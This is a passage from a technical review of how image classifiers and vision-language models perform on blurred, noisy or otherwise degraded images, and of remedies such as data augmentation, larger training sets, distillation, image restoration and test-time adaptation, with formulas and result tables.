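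Rehman and Shafique tested seven models on science questions with blurred, rotated, cropped or low-contrast images. On school chemistry questions, the average loss was 1.1 points for InternVL2.5-8B, 3.1 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 4.9 for GPT-4.1 and 15.0 for Claude Opus 4.7.

There are reasons to be cautious about these results. Claude Opus 4.7 got no answers right on a harder chemistry set, even with clean images. Most of the scores on that set are multiples of 1/46, so it probably had 46 questions, and a model that guessed would probably get some right. Rehman and Shafique repeated the test, got the same result, and say it is not just a software error, but they give no single cause. A problem with the prompt or with how the software read the answers would produce the same result. LLaVA-NeXT had exactly the same average accuracy on clean and corrupted images in two of the three sets, which suggests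 it made little use of the images.

### Frontier models in late 2026

*Believing Is Seeing* (2026) tests how strongly an image influences a model when the image contradicts the expectation set by the text. The model completes a statement about an unusual picture with one word, and the test measures how often that word fits the picture rather than the expectation. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon followed the picture in 95.1% of 314 cases, in 90.8% with blurred pictures and in 92.4% with added noise. Blur nearly doubled the share of answers that did not follow the picture, from 4.9% to 9.2%, but that share remained small. The results cover one strength of each degradation and a task that usually depends on the main objects in the picture, so they do not show how well the model would read a blurred chart.

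*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) asked models to predict how much accuracy they would lose on tasks such as reading text and charts when the images were lower in resolution, blurred, noisy, JPEG-compressed or partly hidden. Of 25 models, 23 overestimated their loss under blur, often predicting that their accuracy would fall to zero when it fell only to the level of guessing. The errors of GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were 2 and 3 points larger than those of a reference prediction, compared with an average of 15 points larger for the open models.

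Predicting an average loss is easier than noticing a lost detail in a particular photograph. *Know When to Zoom* examined the questions that models answered correctly only when given tiles. On these questions, two Claude models had given confident wrong answers to the full photograph 5% and 9% of the time, and two Gemini models 43% and 48%.

### Cropping and correcting images with tools

Some models can request a crop of the image while they reason, an approach that OpenAI's o3 model made popular. The crop comes from the original file, so it can restore detail lost when software shrank the full picture, but not detail the camera never recorded. Zooming is also a simple kind of feedback, because the model's first interpretation can determine which pixels it receives next, although zooming doesn't change how the model's layers work.

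Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025) write in *Thinking with Programming Vision* that crop tools often raise accuracy by only 2% to 5%, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can achieve as much without the tools. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) cites recent findings that most of the gain from training with tools comes from the model's own ability rather than from the crops it receives.

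Tools also made little difference to a newer model on clear pictures. In *CueClash* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 judged three-dimensional relations between objects correctly in 85.7% of cases, compared with 86.5% when it used step-by-step reasoning and 86.3% when it used tools. Defining exactly where each relation begins and ends raised the score to 93.2%, so many errors came from unclear definitions rather than a failure to extract detail.

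Guo and colleagues wanted a task that requires tools, so they tested models on rotated and flipped images. GPT-4o scored 83.1% on a test of reading text in upright images, but averaged 46.6% across three rotations and two kinds of flip. Its lowest score, 12.9%, came on images flipped top to bottom. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 87.1% to an average of 57.7%. Rotating or flipping an image moves its pixels without removing any, so missing information cannot explain these drops.

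To address this, they trained Qwen models to write short programs that rotate, flip, crop or otherwise process the image before answering. They trained the models first on about 5,000 worked examples, then with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 problems. The reward included a bonus for using the right tool. Some models learned to earn the bonus by trying every rotation in turn, so the researchers added a penalty for unnecessary steps. They report large improvements for Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. These improvements may not carry over to degraded images, because a program can undo a rotation exactly but can only estimate what strong blur or noise has hidden.

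## Training on degraded images and on larger datasets

If networks fail on degraded images because they were trained on clean ones, adding degraded images to the training set should help. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes this kind of data augmentation as a dominant approach to corruption robustness. The main uncertainty is whether a network trained this way also performs well on types of degradation absent from its training set.

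### Training on one distortion at a time

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, collected 82,880 answers from people who sorted 12 kinds of altered image into 16 categories. The 2021 comparison used the same procedure. Three networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs did about as well as people when only the colours changed, slightly worse at low contrast, and much worse under noise, blur and rotation. For images with strong noise, ResNet-152 almost always answered "bottle".

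The researchers then trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on the ImageNet photographs that belong to the 16 categories, about a fifth of the full collection. They trained each network on one kind of distortion, at strengths drawn at random from those in the test. Each network far outperformed people on the distortion it was trained on, so an ordinary convolutional network can learn to handle strong blur or noise.

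Training on one distortion slightly improved accuracy on a few others and lowered it on the rest. The clearest failure involved two kinds of noise that look much alike to people. Uniform noise adds a random amount, within fixed limits, to every pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels black or white. A network trained on either one scored close to the 6.25% expected from guessing when tested on the other.

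Training on more distortions did not solve this. Two further networks were trained on eight kinds of image at once, with one of the two noise types left out. They reached high accuracy on all eight but only 11% to 14% on the omitted noise type, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on that noise.

A mismatch between training and use clearly caused these failures, since training on the right images removed them. But the experiment also counts against augmentation as a general remedy. As Geirhos and colleagues point out, the number of possible distortions is unlimited, so nobody can train on all of them. The result is limited because the researchers had no human data for salt-and-pepper noise and relied on an informal comparison. They also applied only one distortion to each training image, which gives less variety than later methods do.

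### How AugMix creates varied training images

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, tried to make training images so varied that a network could not simply memorise particular distortions. For each photograph, their software takes these steps:

1. It picks one to three simple edits at random, such as rotating the picture, shifting it or reducing the number of colour levels, and applies them one after another. It does this three times, starting from the original each time.
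2. It averages the three edited pictures pixel by pixel, using random weights that add up to 1.
3. It blends this average with the original photograph in a random proportion.

If the three weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the original makes up 40% of the final blend, the edited pictures contribute 30%, 18% and 12%. A long chain of edits can make a picture unrecognisable, but blending keeps the result close to the original.

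The software creates two such blends of every photograph, and training encourages the network to give similar answers to all three versions. If *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes for the original and the two blends, the quantity that training reduces is

loss = classification loss on the original + λ × JS(*p*₀, *p*₁, *p*₂)

where λ sets the importance of consistency. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the three sets of probabilities lie from their average *M*:

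JS = [KL(*p*₀, *M*) + KL(*p*₁, *M*) + KL(*p*₂, *M*)] / 3

KL(*p*, *M*) is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*M*) over the classes, and it is zero when *p* and *M* are identical. For example, a network that classifies images as "dog" or "cat" might give "dog" a probability of 0.9 for the original, 0.9 for one blend and 0.3 for the other. The average probability of "dog" is then 0.7, and JS is about 0.19. If the last probability were 0.8 instead of 0.3, JS would be about 0.009.

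To keep the test fair, Hendrycks and colleagues left out of AugMix any edit that overlaps with the ImageNet-C corruptions, such as noise, blur and changes in brightness or contrast. AugMix still lowered the mean corruption error of a ResNet-50 from 80.6% to 68.4%. The corruption error fell from 79% to 65% for Gaussian noise, from 84% to 66% for motion blur and from 90% to 80% for frosted glass. The error on clean images also fell, from 23.9% to 22.4%.

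In a separate test on CIFAR-10-C, most of the improvement came from the variety of the training images. With ordinary training, a convolutional network misclassified 26.9% of the corrupted images. Random chains of edits reduced this to 17.0%, mixing the chains to 13.1%, and adding the consistency term to 11.2%.

### Resemblance between training edits and test corruptions

AugMix can overlay a photograph with shifted copies of itself, which looks much like motion blur even though AugMix includes no blur operation. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie asked how much of the improvement from augmentation comes from such resemblances between augmentations and corruptions in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021).

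One study described every edit and every corruption by the average change it makes to the features in a network's last hidden layer. For a given augmentation method, it sampled 100,000 edits and measured the distance from a corruption to the nearest edit. It then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with all 512 combinations of nine basic edits. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, error tended to be lower when this distance was smaller, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Brightness was an exception. Horizontal shifts brought the training images closer to motion blur, and an edit that inserts bright pixels brought them closer to impulse noise.

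If the edits help because they resemble the test corruptions, they should help less on corruptions they do not resemble. To test this, Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and chose the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that both sets were about equally hard for an ordinary ResNet-50. The table gives average error rates, not mean corruption errors. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square areas of a picture, AutoAugment uses edits selected for their effect on accuracy on clean images, and DeepAugment alters an image's representation inside another network.

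| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on new corruptions | Improvement on ImageNet-C (points) | Improvement on new corruptions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian performed equally well on ImageNet-C, but on a new set of corruptions AugMix kept about 60% of its improvement and Patch Gaussian only about 12%. Robust networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop, so the new corruptions were not simply harder.

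Even the 60% figure may be generous, because one of the ten new corruptions is a kind of noise that resembles impulse noise, and all the augmentation methods did much better on it than ordinary training did. Excluding this noise and a checkerboard pattern, AugMix had an error of 54.3%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training and 57.2% for Patch Gaussian.

Results on the same noise cast some doubt on how general the 2018 failure to transfer between noise types was. The error was 68.6% with ordinary training and fell only to 60.3% with Patch Gaussian, but a method that keeps adapting its training noise to the network's weaknesses reduced it to 35.8%. That network's other training settings also differed, so the noise may not explain the whole improvement. Still, training on noise can help with a new kind of noise if the training noise varies in the right way.

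Mintun and colleagues also found that a network needs few examples of a corruption to learn to handle it. They trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise and gradually reduced the share of noise. The error on impulse noise stayed low until the share was almost zero. Adding many kinds of edit therefore has little downside, because each can be rare. A network might similarly learn to handle a degradation that affects only a small fraction of the photographs in a very large collection.

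### Larger models and larger collections

Larger models trained on larger datasets have far surpassed the ResNet-50 scores above. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) describes Google's ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion weights trained on about four billion images. The paper reports an average accuracy of 83.7% on ImageNet-C, or an error of 16.3%. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix had an error of 49.2% in the tests by Mintun and colleagues.

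A smaller vision transformer, ViT-L/32, reached 70.1%. Model size may not explain the whole difference, because ViT-L/32 also cuts images into patches 32 pixels wide rather than 14. One version of ViT-22B had a shape bias of 87%, not far below that of people, although it was not explicitly trained to favour shape.

More recent encoders do not show a simple relation between size and robustness. *DINOv3* (2025) compares several by keeping each encoder unchanged, training a linear classifier on its output with clean ImageNet photographs, and testing the combination on ImageNet-C. Lower scores are better, and because they are not accuracies, they cannot be compared directly with ViT-22B's 83.7%.

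| Encoder | Training material | Accuracy on clean images | ImageNet-C score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 88.4% | 19.6 |
| Perception Encoder | Images and text | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 87.3% | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images and text | 89.1% | 30.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | Images and text | 87.9% | 33.0 |

DINOv3 has about 7 billion weights and was trained on about 1.7 billion images without labels or captions. EVA-CLIP has 18 billion weights but the worst score of the five encoders. SigLIP 2 was more accurate than DINOv3 on clean images but clearly less robust, so neither size nor clean accuracy guarantees robustness. The encoders differ in their data, training objective and size, and the comparison does not show which of these matters most.

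*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) examined these factors separately for CLIP. It found that the main reason for CLIP's robustness to natural distribution shifts was which images the training set contained, not the number of images, the use of captions or the training objective. On this account, web-scale collections help because they are varied, and adding more pictures of the same kind would achieve much less.

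### General robustness or familiar images

Varied training data could help in two ways. The network might learn features that work on any image, or the training data might just include images like those in the test. Li and colleagues suspected the second explanation when they found ImageNet-C's corruptions in web data. Two experiments have tested it by removing images from CLIP's training set, though they concern sketches and paintings rather than blur or noise.

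In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) examined ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings of ImageNet's classes. They found that 3.1% of the drawings had near-duplicates in LAION's 400-million-image collection, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP was also more accurate on drawings that resembled its training data, recognising about 35% of those with no close match and up to 69% of those with duplicates.

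They then pruned LAION so that it was no more similar to the test drawings than ImageNet is. For each drawing, they used a CLIP encoder to find the most similar ImageNet training image, then removed every LAION image that was more similar than that. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images, or 4%. When they retrained CLIP from scratch on the remaining images, its accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to reach only about 14%. The closest matches therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

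This seemed to favour general robustness, but removing the closest matches left many other drawings in the collection. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, CLIP could still learn from sketches of cats. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a similarly filtered collection from the earlier work still held at least 11 million renditions (drawings, paintings and other stylised pictures).

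They therefore tried to remove all renditions from the training data. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers to sort the rest. They set the classifiers strictly enough that about 98% of the images selected as natural were natural. This left 57 million images. They trained one CLIP model on these and others on collections of the same size that included renditions.

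| Training images (57 million each) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

CLIP trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on them as CLIP trained on a random sample of images, although it was slightly better on natural images. Only an estimated 8% to 14% of the random sample were renditions, and many other images were ambiguous. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so adding natural images did not make up for the missing renditions. Natural images still helped, because a model trained on more of them needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

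The two results are consistent if CLIP can transfer what it learns from one drawing to another but is much less able to transfer it from photographs to drawings. The 2024 experiment is the stronger test of generalisation because it removes the whole category. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same to hold for other kinds of image, but they did not test degradations. Blur and noise could give a different result because they do not replace the object with a drawing of it, and because they range continuously from invisible to severe. That range would also make it hard to decide which photographs to remove.

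The best large models matched or beat people on the unfamiliar distortions of LAION-C, so their advantage over a ResNet-50 must include some ability to handle new distortions. It remains unknown how much of their high score on ordinary blur and noise comes from this ability. Finding out would require training a large model on a web collection with the blurred and noisy photographs removed.

### Clean accuracy, computing power and small devices

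Improving robustness does not always reduce accuracy on clean images. AugMix improved both. Adding pictures with misleading textures to the training set lowered AugMix's mean corruption error further, from 68.4% to 64.9%, but raised the error on clean images from 22.4% to 25.2%. Fine-tuning a model for a particular task can undo some of the benefit of training on a large dataset. Erol cites a test of 84 CLIP models which showed that fine-tuning can reduce a helpful bias towards shape.

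Augmentation adds computation during training but not when the network is used. AugMix's consistency term requires predictions for three versions of every photograph, so each pass through the training set involves three times as many images. Larger models need more computation for every image they process, which matters for a phone or a battery-powered camera.

One solution is distillation, training a small network to reproduce the output of a large one. *DINOv3* reports results for a family of vision transformers distilled from its largest model. The table shows each model's size, the billions of arithmetic operations it needs for a 512×512-pixel image, and its accuracy on three tests. The ordinary photographs come from ImageNet, with improved labels. ObjectNet shows objects in unusual positions and from unusual angles, and ImageNet-R contains renditions of objects.

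| Model | Weights (millions) | Operations (billions) | Ordinary photographs | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21 | 63 | 87.0% | 50.9% | 60.4% |
| ViT-B | 86 | 216 | 89.3% | 64.1% | 76.7% |
| ViT-L | 300 | 721 | 90.2% | 74.8% | 88.1% |
| ViT-H+ | 840 | 1,903 | 90.3% | 78.6% | 90.0% |
| Largest model | 6,716 | 14,515 | 90.4% | 79.0% | 91.1% |

The 840-million-weight model is almost as accurate as the largest one and uses about an eighth of the computation. The smallest model uses 230 times less computation than the largest. Its accuracy is only 3.4 points lower on ordinary photographs, but 28 points lower on ObjectNet and 31 on ImageNet-R. A developer who tested only on ordinary photographs would miss most of this loss. These tests do not measure the effect of image quality, so the loss on dark or blurred pictures could be larger or smaller.

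Distillation can make a small network more robust than conventional training does. *DINOv3* compares two versions of ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network with 89 million weights. At 256×256 pixels, the version trained on labelled images scored 89.3% on ordinary photographs and 57.3% on ImageNet-R, while the distilled version scored 88.5% and 77.2%. Distillation can therefore bring much of the robustness gained from a large dataset to devices that cannot run the original model.

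### Degradations that no dataset contains

Even a collection of billions of images cannot include everything a camera might record. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a shower of confetti, through which people can recognise objects even if they have never seen one before. A self-driving car should be able to do the same without having trained on confetti. Mintun and colleagues mention glare, which a driving system might fail to handle even if it does well on the usual tests.

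Combined corruptions add to the difficulty, because a real photograph may be dark, blurred and compressed at once. ImageNet-C has 75 settings, one for each corruption and severity. Combining two different corruptions gives 2,625 settings and combining three gives 56,875, even if order is ignored. A network does not need examples of every setting if it can generalise between similar ones, but the results for uniform and salt-and-pepper noise show that people cannot reliably judge by eye which settings a network will treat as similar.

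A developer who can anticipate a degradation can add it to the training set, and degrading a small share of the images may be enough. For degradations that can't be anticipated, Mintun and colleagues recommend dividing corruptions into training, validation and test sets, as researchers already do with images. The corruptions in each set must look different to the network, not just have different names. By that standard ImageNet-C is a small test, since 15 corruptions are too few to represent all the ways an image can degrade.

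## Repairing the image or adjusting the network during use

Developers cannot anticipate every degradation during training, so they also look for ways to handle degradation during use. Restoration estimates the clean image from the degraded one, and the network then classifies that estimate. Test-time adaptation instead adjusts the network, using the unlabelled images that arrive in use. Both can reduce a mismatch between training and use, but restoration can help even without one.

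### Why processing can help without adding information

By the data processing inequality, restoration cannot add information about an image's label, so it cannot help the best possible classifier. Real classifiers have to learn from a limited number of examples, and Turgeman and Tirer prove that processing can help them. Their proof uses the same two-class model as before, in which images scatter around an average of −μ or +μ with noise of standard deviation σ, and *S* = ‖μ‖²/σ². The classifier does not know the two averages. It estimates each from *N* training images and then chooses the nearer estimate. For images of *d* pixels, its error is about

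Q(√*S* / √((*d*/(2*S*) + 1)/*N* + *d*/(4*SN*²) + 1))

With unlimited training images, the terms that contain *N* vanish, which leaves Q(√*S*), the lowest possible error. With few training images, the error grows with *d*, because averaging *N* images leaves noise with a variance of σ²/*N* at every pixel. The squared distance between an estimated average and the true one is therefore about *d*σ²/*N*.

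For example, let *S* = 4, σ = 1 and *N* = 100, so that each true average is 2 units from the midpoint between the classes. With 1,000 pixels, the estimates are typically 3.2 units from the true averages, and the error is 9.2%. If software reduces each image to 100 numbers while keeping the whole difference between the classes, the estimates are only about 1 unit off, and the error falls to 3.0%, close to the minimum of 2.3%. If there are 10,000 training images per class, the error is about 2.3% with or without the reduction.

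The reduction works only if it keeps the direction in which the classes differ. Turgeman and Tirer show that software can learn a suitable reduction from unlabelled images, which are usually much easier to collect than labelled ones. According to their approximation, which is accurate for images with many pixels, such a reduction lowers the error for every finite *N* when both classes have equally many training images. The relative gain is greatest at a moderate *N*, because the classifier is guessing with or without the reduction when it has almost no training images, and the reduction is no longer needed when it has very many.

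Turgeman and Tirer found the same pattern in real networks. They added Gaussian noise of the same strength to the CIFAR-10 training and test images, so there was no mismatch between the two sets. They then trained one ResNet-18 on the noisy images and another on denoised versions. The denoiser had learned from 15,000 separate images without labels. The table shows error rates for the weaker of two noise levels.

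| Labelled training images | Error on noisy images | Error on denoised images | Errors eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71.1% | 63.3% | 11% |
| 5,000 | 60.4% | 49.8% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 46.2% | 42.4% | 8% |
| 35,000 | 35.8% | 33.8% | 5% |

The results were similar when the denoiser learned from noisy images alone, so access to clean pictures does not explain the gain.

An encoder helped more than a denoiser. For Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes, Turgeman and Tirer trained an encoder on unlabelled noisy images to turn each picture into 256 numbers, then trained a small classifier on those numbers. At the lower noise level, the error with 5,000 labelled images was 48.7%, compared with 80.0% for a ResNet-50 trained directly on the noisy pictures. With 50,000, the errors were 36.6% and 40.1%. The encoder was a vision transformer, so part of the difference may come from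 the architecture. Still, the shrinking gap fits the theory, and it suggests that large encoders trained without labels are useful for degraded images partly because they reduce how much a classifier has to learn from labelled examples.

### Repairing images for a fixed network

Restoration is more clearly useful when a network was trained on clean images and the user cannot retrain it, for example because it runs on another company's servers. Repaired images resemble the training images more closely, so the network should classify them better.

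Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Recognition-Aware Image Processing*, measured the benefit on ImageNet. They shrank photographs to a quarter of their width and height, added Gaussian noise, or compressed them strongly as JPEG files, and trained a separate repair network for each of the three degradations. An ordinary repair network learns to make its output match the original picture pixel by pixel. Liu and colleagues also trained repair networks to reduce the sum

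image error + λ × recognition error

where the recognition error comes from a fixed classifier that receives the repaired picture, and λ sets its importance. The table shows the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50, which scores 76.2% on the original photographs.

| Repair | Shrunken images | Noisy images | JPEG images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 55.8% | 47.7% |
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 68.0% | 53.8% |
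| Trained with recognition error | 67.3% | 71.2% | 63.6% |

Ordinary repair recovered 60% of the accuracy lost to noise but only about 20% of that lost to compression. For another network, VGG-16, ordinary repair of JPEG images lowered accuracy from 43.9% to 42.4%, whereas repair trained with the recognition error raised it to 56.7%. Repair can therefore bring an image closer to the original by the usual measures without making it easier for a network to recognise.

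Liu and colleagues tested whether a repair network had only learned to exploit the quirks of one classifier. They trained it with ResNet-18 and tested its output on other classifiers. On shrunken images, ResNet-50 reached 66.7% accuracy, almost as high as with a repair network trained for it. VGG-16 reached 58.2%, compared with 50.2% after ordinary repair and 61.9% after repair trained for VGG-16. Most of the benefit carried over, so the repair network must bring out detail that many classifiers use.

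These repair networks were trained on the same kind and strength of degradation they were tested on. A camera may produce a different mixture of noise, blur and compression, and the repair network's input can then differ from its training images, which is the same mismatch it is meant to remove.

### Training the processing and the network together

If developers can retrain the classifier, they can train the image processing along with it. Diamond and colleagues did this in *Dirty Pixels* by placing a small processing unit in front of Inception-v4. For noisy images without blur, the unit first rescales the pixel values so that the noise is about equally strong in bright and dark areas. Learned filters then pick out patterns, a small network adjusts the filters' responses, and the unit combines the result with the recorded image. For blurred images, the unit also uses the lens's measured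 blur to partly reverse the blurring. Training software can calculate how a small change to any filter affects the classification error, so it adjusts the unit and the classifier together.

They compared this with two simpler remedies, cleaning the image with a conventional algorithm and retraining Inception-v4 on degraded images. They simulated the noise and lens blur of a phone camera on ImageNet photographs.

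| Method | 3 lux | 6 lux | 6 lux, blur near the edge of the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 45.5% | 63.6% | 37.7% |
| Conventional processing | 32.2% or 47.4% | 56.0% or 67.0% | 36.2% |
| Retrained network | 64.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% |
| Processing and network trained together | 69.6% | 74.8% | 66.0% |

At 3 lux, conventional processing lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points with one denoising algorithm and raised it by two with another. Retraining the network added 19 points, and joint training added another five.

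The jointly trained unit's images contained more noise than those from conventional denoisers and scored worse on peak signal-to-noise ratio, the usual measure of closeness to the original. But they kept more fine detail, such as the texture of a pile of jelly beans, which conventional denoisers smoothed away. Noise that spoils a picture for a human viewer may do little harm to a retrained network, but the network cannot recover lost texture.

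The processing unit must be given the noise level and blur in advance, and Diamond and colleagues trained a separate system for each condition. They suggest running several of these systems and using the most confident answer. The combined system also has more layers than Inception-v4 alone, so the test does not show how much of the last five points came from the built-in information about the camera and how much from the larger network.

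### Recognition from raw sensor data

Every step in a camera's image signal processor can lose information, so a network might do better with the raw sensor readings. To test this in *ISP4ML*, Hansen, Vilkin and colleagues (2019) converted ImageNet photographs into simulated raw data, which had one colour value per pixel and included sensor noise. They trained some networks on these data and others on the same data after a camera's processing had turned them into pictures.

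Processing the pictures improved results. ResNet-50 reached 71.0% with processing and 67.5% without it, and the larger ResNet-101 reached 72.3% and 70.1%. For MobileNets, small networks designed for phones, processing added 7.0 points on average. The gain was smaller for larger networks, which suggests that a large network can learn to do part of the processing itself.

Most of the benefit came from tone mapping. Together with a simple correction of the black level, it raised the MobileNets' accuracy by an average of 5.8 points. Raw values are proportional to the amount of light, so in a scene with a bright sky most of the other pixels are close to zero. Hansen and colleagues found that networks learn poorly from such uneven values, and tone mapping spreads them out. Conventional denoising raised accuracy by only 0.3 points on raw images and 0.1 on processed ones, and in several cases it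 lowered accuracy. This denoising result agrees with those of Diamond and colleagues.

Processing also made networks less dependent on a particular camera. Hansen and colleagues report that, in a test with two different sensors, it improved how well networks transferred from one to the other by 17.5%. It needs only about 1,000 operations per pixel, compared with about a million for neural networks that perform the same task.

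These results do not settle whether raw data would be better in the dark. Hansen and colleagues started from finished photographs, so their raw data lacked whatever the original cameras had discarded. The network designs also came from research on ordinary pictures, and the tests did not focus on low light. The *Dirty Pixels* experiment is more relevant to dark scenes. In it, processing that a network learned for its own task worked better than either unprocessed data or conventional denoising. However, the experiment also used simulated images, and it left out the colour filters that make real raw data harder to use.

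### Detail that restoration invents

Many clean pictures could have produced the same badly degraded one. A restorer trained to minimise the average pixel error tends to blend these possibilities, so its output is blurry where they differ. A generative restorer has learned what typical pictures look like and produces one sharp possibility instead, but its details may be wrong.

Take the earlier example of a blurred digit that is a 3 in 70% of cases and an 8 in the other 30%. A classifier that always answers "3" is right 70% of the time. A generative restorer that draws possible originals at random, in proportion to their probability, will show a 3 in 70% of its pictures and an 8 in 30%. The digit in its picture matches the real one in only

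0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

of cases. The restored digit is also sharp, so a classifier will probably be confident about it either way. The restoration has hidden the uncertainty that was visible in the blurred image.

Generating many restored pictures instead of one avoids this problem. If 70 out of 100 show a 3 and 30 show an 8, the software can report both possibilities. Lee and colleagues used a generative model in this way for single-photon measurements. The proportions are right only if the model's training pictures resemble the scene. Otherwise, the restored pictures may all show the same wrong detail.

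### Re-estimating the stored averages

One simple form of test-time adaptation corrects the mean *m* and variance *v* that batch normalisation stores for each filter. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, replaced them with a mixture of the stored values and values measured on *n* new images:

*m* = (*W* × stored mean + *n* × new mean) / (*W* + *n*)

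*v* = (*W* × stored variance + *n* × new variance) / (*W* + *n*)

The stored values count as much as *W* new images. In the earlier example of an edge filter, noise raised the standard deviation of the output from 50 to 112, so the normalised values were spread 2.2 times as widely as in training. With *W* = 16 and eight new images, the corrected standard deviation is 76 and the spread falls to 1.5 times that in training. With 64 new images, it falls to 1.1 times. The method requires no labels and leaves the network's weights unchanged.

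The table shows the effect on a ResNet-50 tested on ImageNet-C. A lower mean corruption error is better.

| New images used | Mean corruption error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 39.2% |
| 8 | 65.0% | 48.6% |
| 50,000 | 62.2% | 50.7% |

Correction using even a single image reduced the mean corruption error to 71.4%. The correction improved all 25 standard networks that Schneider and colleagues tried, usually by about 10 points. It also helped networks already trained on altered images. For a ResNet-50 trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment, the mean corruption error fell from 53.6% to 45.4%, so augmentation had not removed the whole mismatch.

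*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a ResNet-18's accuracy on separate corruptions in CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity. These results show what the correction can and cannot fix.

| Corruption | Stored averages | New averages |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 33.9% | 86.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 25.8% | 66.2% |
| Defocus blur | 56.6% | 87.2% |
| Fog | 73.5% | 84.7% |
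| Brightness | 91.2% | 90.6% |
| JPEG | 73.1% | 71.4% |

The largest gain was for contrast, because the right averages can almost completely undo its effect on the first layer. More surprisingly, the new averages eliminated more than half of the errors caused by noise, even though they leave the noise in place. Much of the harm must therefore have come from values outside the range that the later layers had learned to handle, not from detail hidden by the noise. The new averages slightly lowered accuracy under JPEG compression and brightening.

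The correction may be unnecessary for networks trained on very large collections. Schneider and colleagues tested a ResNeXt-101, another convolutional network, with and without earlier training on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. Without that training, new averages reduced the mean corruption error from 66.6% to 56.7%. With it, the error barely changed, from 51.7% to 51.6%, and for a larger version it rose from 45.7% to 47.3%. These results support the view that varied training data reduce the mismatch in advance. Other kinds of adaptation can still help such networks. CLIP also learned from a huge web collection, and when Bao and colleagues adjusted it during use, its accuracy on the most severe ImageNet-C images rose by seven points.

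### Adjusting the network to make it more certain

New averages correct the scale of a filter's output but not what the network does with it. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, also adjust the weights γ and β, which stretch and shift each output after normalisation and make up less than 1% of a network's weights. Adjusting weights usually requires labels. Tent uses the network's own uncertainty instead, which it measures as the entropy

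*H* = −sum of *p* ln *p* over the classes

where *p* is the probability that the network gives to a class. If there are two classes, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give an entropy of 0.67, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. Wang and colleagues found that predictions with low entropy were more often right and that stronger corruption raised the entropy. Each batch of images goes through these steps:

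1. The software measures new means and variances on the batch.
2. The network classifies the images.
3. The software calculates the average entropy and shifts every γ and β slightly in the direction that reduces it.
4. The network uses the new γ and β from the next batch onwards.

On ImageNet-C, Tent reduced the average error of a ResNet-50 to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for new averages alone. AugMix, which changes the training instead, had an error of 51.7%. In the tests by Schneider and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-50 had an error of about 61%, so Tent eliminated more than a quarter of the errors without using labels. An adjustment this small cannot teach the network many new features, so it must have made better use of features the network already had. This counts against the idea that the eliminated errors came from missing information or an unsuitable architecture.

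However, entropy measures how certain a network is, not whether it is correct, so Tent can make a network that is mostly wrong more certain of its mistakes. Wang and colleagues saw this with a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographs of house numbers, a much larger change than noise or blur. Tent raised its error from 71.3% without adaptation to 79.8%.

### Small, uniform and mixed batches

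In most early tests, the software received batches of dozens of images in random order, all with the same corruption. A camera in use rarely produces such batches.

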